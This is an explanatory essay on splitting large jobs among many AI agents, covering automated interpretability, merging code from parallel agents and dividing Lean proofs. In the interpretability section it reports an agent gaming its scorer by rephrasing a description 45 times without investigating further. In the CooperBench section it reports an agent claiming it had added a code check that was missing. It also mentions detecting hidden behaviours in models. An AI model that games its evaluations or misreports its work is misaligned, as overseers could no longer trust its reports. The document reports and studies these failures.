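Telling agents to believe a teammate who disagrees would be a risky way to fix this. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents that trusted lone dissenters more would do better on hidden profiles but worse in this experiment.

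More capable models did better on both of Anthropic's tests, but they don't always share better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models as agents that were told to help each other and lost nothing by helping. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

More agents can also make it harder to combine partial knowledge. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw describes an experiment in which each agent saw only a small part of a flag and the group had to identify the country. Accuracy rose as groups grew to 16 agents, then fell as they grew to 128. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right answer, while 64 split between two countries. A larger group sees more of the flag, but it also has more agents whose part fits the wrong country, and they can reinforce each other's wrong answer. Having a lead agent read all the reports helped if the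 lead was a strong model. Groups of GPT-4o agents got their best result with GPT-5.4 as the lead and did much worse with GPT-4o as the lead.

The problem remained in everyday tasks with recent models. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group got a worse outcome when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents sharing a budget did better with a named leader and clearly stated priorities. For the food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering rescued more failed orders than trying again did.

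## Dividing a large neural network into regions for study

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute, seems to be a large job that agents can share with little coordination, because they have almost nothing to tell one another. Anthropic (2023) described the plan as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, then using the components and their interactions to reason about the whole. A large model has millions of components, far too many for people to examine by hand, but thousands of copies of an agent could each study one region of the network, such as a few hundred components in one layer.

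The most obvious component is the neuron. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. A neuron calculates a single number, its activation, from the list. It then multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by this activation and adds the result to the list, where it can affect later layers. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is strong.

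A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for one recognizable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or writing in the first person. Many neurons fire on several things that seem unrelated, so researchers have often looked for features that combine many neurons. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Its training minimizes:

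‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here x is the layer's activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and each z is the strength of one feature. The first term penalizes errors in x̂, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers have trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features for one model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

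A circuit is a group of neurons or features that carry out a computation together. When a model completes "The capital of the state containing Chicago is", its Chicago features might activate features for Illinois, which then activate features for Springfield.

### Describing one feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system in which an agent investigates one feature at a time:

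1. The system runs the model on a large body of text and finds the passages where the feature is most active.
2. The agent reads these passages and proposes descriptions of what they have in common.
3. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, and runs the model on all of them.
4. It scores the description on seven measures, including how clearly the activations separate the two groups of texts.
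5. It revises the description where the score was weakest and tests again, for about five rounds at most. If two very different descriptions do equally well, it reports that the feature has more than one meaning.

One feature shows why testing matters. A description written in a single pass, from the passages alone, linked it to expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

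Agents can do this on thousands of features with almost no communication. Each agent needs a copy of the network, the records of its activations and the number of a feature. Another agent's discoveries can't change when that feature fires, so the job meets nearly all the conditions for independent work. The team must first train the autoencoder and record the activations, but it only needs to do this once.

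### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried an early version of this on a whole model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One description, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". To score a description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of a text, then compared the predictions with the real activations, with a perfect match scoring 1.

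The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 of them, or about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons in that high-scoring group were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether a neuron fired on every text that mentioned the concept in its description and on no others. They also tested whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

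The work divided well because each neuron could be described independently of the others. More copies of GPT-4 would have finished sooner, but the descriptions would have been just as poor.

### Agents that run experiments

The best recent descriptions are far more useful. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used agents to experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Given only an agent's description of a neuron, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test is fairly easy because passages that made the neuron fire were compared with random text. A description as vague as "American states" would rule out most random passages, even if the neuron fired only on Colorado.

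In a second, harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which makes the network's predictions worse, and measured how much of this damage they could repair by replacing the neuron with activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, they repaired 73% of what such a replacement could possibly repair. The agents' descriptions also helped a model write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

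Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, as does Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project. Cammarata says that project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now estimates from preliminary audits of another Qwen model that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The percentage depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore activations and on what they count as one job.

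It is less clear how much the experiments themselves add. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study, a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each ranking included one original description and up to four revisions, so a random ranking would put a revision first up to 80% of the time.

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found no gain from giving Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing descriptions and for turning features up or down. They compared its descriptions with single-pass descriptions and with those of human experts. The table shows the average scores on 27 features.

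| Who wrote the description | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single pass by a model | 83.8% |
| Agent with experiments | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 67.6% |

The experts probably did better work than their scores suggest. The test measured whether a judge model could use a feature's description to tell which sentences activated the feature. For one feature, the single-pass description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. An expert found that the feature also responded to "thus far" and "to date", but the description that included them scored 59%. The judge seems to have had trouble applying the longer description.

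The agent, meanwhile, learned to tailor its answers to the scorer. In one run it rephrased its answer 45 times in a row for a gain of 2%, without investigating any further. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both automated methods. With millions of features, hardly anyone will read the descriptions, so an imperfect scorer's mistakes will mostly go unnoticed.

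Agents can also divide the study of circuits. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's output, and through which other features. People have had to spend a lot of time grouping related features in these graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features using their descriptions. On questions about capitals that needed an intermediate step, the model found a group for that step in 97 of 100 cases.

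They then had the model annotate 1,000 graphs of how a network completed text from Wikipedia, and another model picked out the ones worth a person's attention. Each graph is a separate job, so a thousand agents could annotate one each. However, the researchers knew in advance which intermediate step to look for in the capitals questions, and a wrong grouping is harder to spot when nobody knows how the network reached its answer.

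*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. It traces the important features and groups them by what activates them and how they affect the output. A language model then describes each group, and the system checks the descriptions.

### Ten million features and 50 trillion pairs

If a network has ten million features and an agent needs two minutes to describe each one, the total work is 20 million minutes, or about 333,000 agent-hours. Working in parallel, 10,000 agents would finish in about 33 hours. If each feature took 20 minutes instead, they would need about two weeks, and 20,000 agents would need about one week.

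The cost depends mostly on whether the agents run experiments. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, calculated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 in a single pass would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At the same prices, ten million features would cost:

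| Method | Cost for ten million features |
|---|---|
| Methods before EleutherAI's | $1.3 million |
| Single pass with Llama 3.1 | $9,000 |
| Single pass with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $57,000 |
| Agent with experiments | $4–17 million |

A large AI company could afford any of these. But the features also interact, and ten million features form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs. Checking every pair would take 10,000 agents about 19,000 years at two minutes per pair, and still about 160 years at one second per pair. There are also about 1.7 × 10²⁰ groups of three.

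Most pairs of features probably interact very little, so the team could start with a shortlist. A program can calculate how strongly two features are connected much faster than an agent can investigate the connection. If it found 50 important partners for each feature, there would be 250 million pairs, which the 10,000 agents could examine in 35 days. But the shortlist might leave out pairs that interact only when a third feature is active, or only on unusual inputs.

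Testing neurons in pairs takes far more replies than testing them one at a time. The *Neuron Persona Library* records what happened when researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The survey took about 1.9 million replies, including repeats at lower strengths. Pushing every pair of neurons in every combination of directions would take at least 390 billion replies for that one question alone.

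### What local descriptions leave out

Ten million accurate descriptions might still not explain what the network does, because most descriptions cover only what makes a component fire. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. An agent can't tell which by collecting more examples of periods. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better explained by their effect on the output, and say that all current automated methods describe these features wrongly.

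Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

Facts are also hard to find in a list of components. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, but an agent that correctly labels one neuron "mountains" still can't tell from that label whether the network stores the height of K2.

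Circuits that cross several layers cause similar trouble. If three agents separately study the layers containing the Chicago, Illinois and Springfield features, each could describe its feature correctly without any of them noticing that the network looks up capitals in two steps.

Even a circuit built from understandable parts can be too large to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active to limit the rise in its prediction errors to 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Descriptions are typically 10–20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with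 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Reading one for each neuron the largest model needs to predict a single token would therefore take roughly 4 million tokens.

That figure is probably too high for most questions, because it covers everything the network does at that token. Someone who wants to know why a model wrote "Springfield" can ignore the neurons that handle punctuation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through neurons, which lets researchers study one behavior at a time.

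Local descriptions can also fit well without predicting how the whole network behaves. Tigges and colleagues' repair test replaced a neuron while the rest of the network ran normally. If every neuron were replaced by its description, small errors in early layers would change what later layers receive. Those errors might cancel out or build up, and the only way to find out is to replace many neurons at once.

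### Comparing neighbors and choosing the units

Agents can fix some of these problems by talking to a few other agents. Two agents may call the same kind of text "legal language" and "contract clauses", or both use the label "bank" when one means rivers and the other means money. A shared glossary would help, and so would comparing features that fire on similar passages or are strongly connected. If each feature needs comparing with only a few others, the number of comparisons stays roughly proportional to the number of features, so the team can still divide the work.

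Agents could also combine descriptions in stages. An agent could read 100 descriptions of 20 tokens each, or 2,000 tokens in total, and write a summary as long as one description. Ten million descriptions would then become 100,000 summaries, then 1,000, then 10, and then a single overview. These four rounds have to happen in order, but agents can write all the summaries within a round at the same time. However, the final overview would leave out almost all the detail, and the first round of summaries might omit a circuit whose parts were in different groups.

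It may help to start from a question instead. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can search for features that distinguish one set of texts from another, such as Spanish texts from texts in other languages, and investigate only those. This avoids describing millions of irrelevant features, but someone has to know what to ask.

Deciding what counts as a component requires some view of the whole network. In the 2023 study, Anthropic's researchers used features instead of neurons because the neuron wasn't a natural unit for human understanding. They also had to choose the number of features, which Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares to a knob for changing the resolution. A small set of features gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large set reveals subtler properties.

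In 2026, several researchers returned to neurons as the unit of study. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a network's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata argues in an essay that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. According to the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone's report on the essay (*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*), autoencoder features respond to a broader range of things than the original neurons do.

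If Cammarata is right, a team that had carefully described ten million autoencoder features would have been studying the wrong units, and an agent working on a single feature would have had little reason to notice. A team can try several ways of dividing a network at the same time, but it has to compare how well each one explains the whole network's behavior before choosing between them, and all the descriptions that follow depend on that choice.

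An agent could also study the whole network at once. Willison describes a November 2026 paper in which GPT-6 Astra read a neural network's weights as plain text, then interpreted and changed the network. This approach can give one agent an overview of a small network, but a model with billions of weights is far too large to fit into an agent's context, so agents would still have to divide it.

### Using many copies for safety

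OpenAI presented the 2023 project as a step towards automating alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It argued that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development" because better models will write better explanations. The company hoped eventually to detect safety problems in its largest models before and after release.

Goodfire's *You and your research agent* makes a stronger prediction, that researchers will discover "scaling laws" that let them use computing power to make models predictably more interpretable, with AI agents likely to play a major role. Cammarata similarly recommends studying a network's own neurons and circuits directly and running experiments "at agentic scale". Goodfire's business depends on interpretability, so it has a reason to be optimistic. But descriptions of individual neurons have become much better since 2023, and agents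 can produce them in bulk, which supports part of its case.

More descriptions may not lead to understanding. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, one of the founders of this kind of research, defends studying small pieces because it gives researchers a firm basis for their claims. The drawback, he says, is that researchers struggle to build up from those pieces to an understanding of large networks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that an original aim of the field was to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody had tested. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not help in those situations.

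The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve more directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic's team also studies models at several levels of abstraction, not only through their smallest parts.

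Lindsey's reasons for these changes include an urgent need to investigate recent misbehavior by AI systems, and the fact that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A company might set the same priorities even if it expected ten thousand agents to eventually explain a whole network, so the changes don't show that full explanations are impossible.

Local work can already help with some safety problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a model before and after further training, and use the differences to help find behaviors that someone has hidden in it. Different agents could check different neurons, and one suspicious neuron might be enough to reveal a hidden behavior. But even if the agents found nothing, the model could still have a hidden behavior that arises only when many ordinary-looking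 neurons act together.

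## Merging changes in software written by many agents

An agent that edits a program may change something other agents rely on, which doesn't happen when each agent describes a different neuron. Software is still easier to divide than a detective novel, because different agents can edit different files at the same time. But functions in one file call functions in others, so the agents have to agree on what each function takes in and returns (its interface). They also have to agree on conventions for the whole program, such as whether prices are in pounds or pence.

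### From two branches to one program

Suppose two agents are working on the code for an online shop, each on its own branch. The code includes a function that looks up an item's price in pounds.

1. Agent A makes the function return pence, to avoid rounding errors, and updates every place that uses it.
2. Agent B adds free delivery for orders over £50. In a new file, it adds up the prices and checks whether the total is more than 50.
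3. Both agents run their tests, and all the tests pass.
4. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, merges the branches. It compares each branch with the version both agents started from, and where only one agent changed something, it keeps that change.
5. The agents edited different files, so Git reports no problem. The shop now gives free delivery on any order over 50 pence.

If both agents had changed the same lines of the checkout page, Git would have stopped the merge and marked those lines for someone to resolve. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) calls this a textual conflict and distinguishes it from two kinds that appear only after a clean merge. In a build conflict, the merged program doesn't compile, for example because agent A's function now requires a currency and agent B's code doesn't supply one. In a semantic conflict, like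 the one over delivery, the program runs but does the wrong thing, because changes that are correct separately cause unintended behavior together (*RefFilter*, 2025).

Git also reports conflicts between compatible changes, such as when two programmers add unrelated functions at the same place in a file (*MergirafSemi*, 2026). Counting textual conflicts is therefore a poor way to judge whether agents' changes fit together.

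Rerunning all the tests on the merged program is safer. A test of the delivery charge that looked up real prices would now fail. But programmers often write tests with made-up prices so that the tests can run without the rest of the shop, and a test like that would still pass.

### Conflicts on GitHub

Xu and colleagues measured textual conflicts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They tried to merge pairs of pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that AI agents had open at the same time in the same project. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two from OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products.

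Even the lower rate produces many conflicts in a large team. Ten simultaneous changes form 45 pairs, and about nine of those would conflict.

The difference between the rates doesn't show that changes made by copies of one agent are easier to merge. Agents from different products overlapped in only 122 of 2,807 projects, and those projects may have been busier than the rest. Some pairs may also have been rival attempts at the same job. In 15% of the conflicts, both agents had created the same file with different contents, and in 27%, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited.

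*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested whether 107,026 pull requests by agents would merge into the main version of each project, and 27.67% conflicted. The study included only pull requests that nobody had merged, about 15% of those in its source data, so the rate for all pull requests is probably lower. About 10% of pull requests that changed around 2 lines conflicted, compared with nearly 30% of those that changed around 25. This suggests that agents should merge small changes often, although large changes may also conflict more because they take longer to write.

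### A controlled test of pairs

Agents might avoid conflicts by talking to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks, each asking for two new features in a real open-source program. Either one agent added both features, or two agents added one each. The two agents could exchange messages but couldn't see each other's code. The researchers then merged the code and ran the tests for both features.

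In one study, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Diyi Yang, who co-wrote the study, gives a similar figure for pairs that probably comes from it.

Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan at the very start, compared with 51.5% of other runs. In one failed run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In another, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it was done. Its partner had no way to verify this, and the check was missing from the merged program. In 42% of the 50 failed runs that the researchers read closely, the main cause was an agent disregarding what its partner had clearly told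 it.

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, success would fall somewhat even without coordination problems. But the actual rates fell faster than they would if features succeeded or failed independently, in which case a rate of 68.6% for two would imply 57% for three and 47% for four.

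The test was harsher than most real projects. The researchers chose features likely to touch the same code, and merged the work only once, at the end, when no agent could repair it. In larger projects, agents can usually merge many times, run the tests and fix what they broke. The models in the test also date from 2025.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

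The team had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a file named after it to a shared folder, and Git stopped two agents from claiming the same task. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and uploaded the result. Textual conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

At first the work was easy to divide. Hundreds of independent tests were failing, so each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to compiling a different small open-source program.

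The Linux kernel couldn't be divided this way, because it was one program that either worked or didn't. Every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. In each run, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent gave some of the new compiler's files back to GCC to narrow down the fault.

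Suppose the kernel has 10,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. If the new compiler handles all the files, every agent sees the same failure first. If each agent instead uses it on only 500 random files, that set contains one faulty file on average, usually a different one from the other agents'. The agent can then find a faulty file in about nine runs by repeatedly halving the set. However, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

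The method needs a finished program that does the same job, which a team building something new wouldn't have. Even with good tests, the agents struggled as the compiler grew, and new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations but didn't fully succeed. The programs the compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

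### Cursor's locks, planners and workers

Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool, has run hundreds of agents on a single project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the agents all had equal status at first. They recorded what they were doing in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 2.5 for 20 agents if 37% of the work has to be done by one agent at a time.

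Cursor then let agents write without locks and rejected any update based on outdated information. This worked better, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Dividing the agents into planners and workers solved most of these problems. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start other planners for particular areas of the code. Each worker completes one task without talking to other workers. With this arrangement, agents wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week, and hundreds of workers ran at once with few conflicts.

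Strict quality control slowed Cursor's team of agents. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that Cursor initially had one agent check and merge all the workers' changes. The team later peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would have given that agent 3.6 seconds for each. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the team, because a single typo could stop all work while many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, and suggests cleaning up a separate version before release.

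Lin reports that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents. But more tokens don't necessarily mean working software, and Cursor itself later said that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

That account, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares the system with a redesigned version. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The table shows the runs with the model Grok 4.5.

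| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old system was busier but achieved less. It built three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries, because planners unaware of one another each designed their own. Cursor had to pause the old system's run, while the new system passed 80% of the tests in four hours. Across four combinations of models, the new system scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, and the old one scored between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new system eventually passed all the tests.

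In the new system, planners make the design decisions and record them in shared documents, and no two planners may decide the same question. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Other agents split files that have grown too large, because most collisions happen in them.

An agent may also change core code that others depend on, as long as it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, so the agents responsible for it see the error, find the comment and adapt their work. In the shop example, agent A could have renamed the price function when it switched to pence. Agent B's code would then have failed to compile instead of offering free delivery.

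Cursor changed all of this at once, so the comparison doesn't show which changes mattered most.

### Translating an existing program

The agents that translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, had far fewer design decisions to make. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

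Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules with Claude for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. With these rules, agents working on different files could make matching choices without asking each other. A trial on three files preceded the full translation.

The full run still went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one folder, and some ran Git commands that hid or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project.

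The translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a task list. They took one package at a time, ran the compiler once, and grouped the errors by file so that different agents could fix different files. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, then gave them a similar list of remaining faults.

### Eighty agents make a game

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. The project had no existing design and no good automatic test. Each agent had its own machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository.

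Anthropic measured the percentage of pull requests that the team merged and how much code the agents shared. An agent's code-sharing score is the average fraction of each of its files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of the file the agent wrote. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and half of another scores about 0.17.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
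| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large teams | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, but both left most open. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. That prevents textual conflicts, but it doesn't ensure that the files work well together. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files.

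All the games were bad, whether Anthropic simply told the agents to form teams, specified the kinds of team or put one agent in charge. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. The agents had poor judgment about what makes a game enjoyable, and better merging couldn't fix that.

### Task graphs that agents can change

Giving a team a shared record of its tasks may help more than changing its instructions. After their experiment with programming teams, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues developed LATTE, a method in which agents draw a task graph and revise it as they work (*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, 2026).

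The lead agent draws the first version. When a worker finds that the job needs another step, it proposes the step and its dependencies. For example, an agent cleaning sales data might find refunds in it and propose a separate analysis of them, which another agent could start as soon as the data is clean. Idle workers can claim any step that is ready. The lead agent can reassign a step to another worker if the first one stalls, and it can order a check of a doubtful result. Each worker sees only its own step and those directly before it, so its context stays short.

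The researchers compared LATTE with four other ways of organizing five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The three tasks were analyzing an unfamiliar dataset, fixing bugs, and adding to a text-processing program. The table gives averages over these tasks, but the token counts and times come only from successful runs.

| Organization | Tokens | Minutes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 148,000 | 3.5 | 80% |
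| Lead agent assigns all tasks | 379,000 | 5.9 | 70% |
| Equal agents | 419,000 | 3.7 | 74% |
| Task graph fixed at the start | 297,000 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Fixed roles, such as architect and tester | 397,000 | 11.5 | 34% |

LATTE's clearest advantage is that it used about a third as many tokens as a team of equals, though it wasn't significantly faster or more accurate than that team. Agents using LATTE overwrote one another's work 4.3 times per run, compared with 35.4 times among equals and 22.8 times under a lead agent that assigned all the work.

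Being able to change the graph mattered less when the agents knew all the steps in advance. On the text-processing task, whose instructions listed every function, teams with a fixed graph were as accurate as teams using LATTE, though they took longer and used more tokens. The main comparison included only teams, so it shows how to run a team more efficiently but not whether a team is better than a single agent. The runs lasted only minutes, and Mieczkowski and colleagues didn't test larger teams.

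### When people have to review the work

A team of agents can produce changes much faster than a person can read them. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours a day reviewing changes and takes 15 minutes on each, for a total of 32 reviews. An agent that finishes one change an hour around the clock produces 24 a day, so two agents produce 48, more than the programmer can review. Adding agents then only makes the queue longer. If other tasks have to wait for an approved change, the review is also on the critical path.

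More reviewers can share the work of reading the code, but someone still has to judge whether the parts fit together sensibly. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler that the 16 agents wrote. One of his main points, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, was that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

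Companies have often kept people closely involved in agents' work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late 2025 study in which 68% of agents in commercial use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the large projects of 2026, agents run for days or weeks, so much of the review happens at the end. Cursor's agents spent over three weeks converting part of its product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review".

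The Bun translation added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a working year, and cancel out most of the time the agents had saved. Sumner read a large sample instead. Two agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and Sumner checked that they were catching real mistakes. When the same kind of mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

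This makes review much faster, but it relies on tests to catch errors in code that nobody reads. The new version of Bun passed all its tests before Sumner merged it, but users still ran into some of the 19 known faults that the translation introduced. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a Rust command that runs only in versions built for debugging, so the step was missing from the released program.

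## Fixed statements and automatic checking in mathematical proofs

Bun's tests missed faults because a test checks only the cases that someone thought to try. A proof checker examines every step of a mathematical argument, so it can establish that a claim holds for infinitely many numbers. To use one, mathematicians write their proofs in a special programming language, such as Lean, and the software either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. Formalizing a proof this way is laborious because mathematicians must write out even the obvious steps that a proof for human readers skips.

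It also makes the work much easier to divide. A proof that uses a lemma depends on the lemma's statement, not on how it is proved. One agent can therefore use a lemma while another is still proving it, as long as both work from exactly the same statement.

### A proof in three lemmas

Take the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. For n = 4, for example, n³ − n is 60. A lead agent could split the proof into three lemmas:

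1. n³ − n is always divisible by 2.
2. n³ − n is always divisible by 3.
3. Any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

Three agents can each prove one lemma while a fourth proves the theorem by applying lemma 3 to the facts in lemmas 1 and 2. Until a lemma is proved, the file has the word "sorry" in place of its proof. Lean checks everything else and warns that the theorem still depends on unproved claims. The warning disappears once all three proofs have been added.

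The four agents don't have to trust each other, because an agent that says it has proved lemma 2 has to submit a proof that Lean accepts. In the experiment with pairs of programming agents, by contrast, one agent reported adding a check that turned out to be missing, and its partner had no way to tell.

Now suppose the lead agent states lemma 3 too generally, as "any number divisible by both a and b is divisible by a × b". This is false, since 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. The fourth agent's proof still passes, because the theorem follows from the false lemma. But the agent working on lemma 3 can't submit a proof, so the theorem stays unproved. That agent may waste hours before it thinks of a counterexample, which it can then use to prove that the lemma is false. The lead agent then adds the condition that a and b have no common factor greater than 1. The fourth agent needs one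 more line to show that 2 and 3 meet this condition, and the proofs of lemmas 1 and 2 remain valid.

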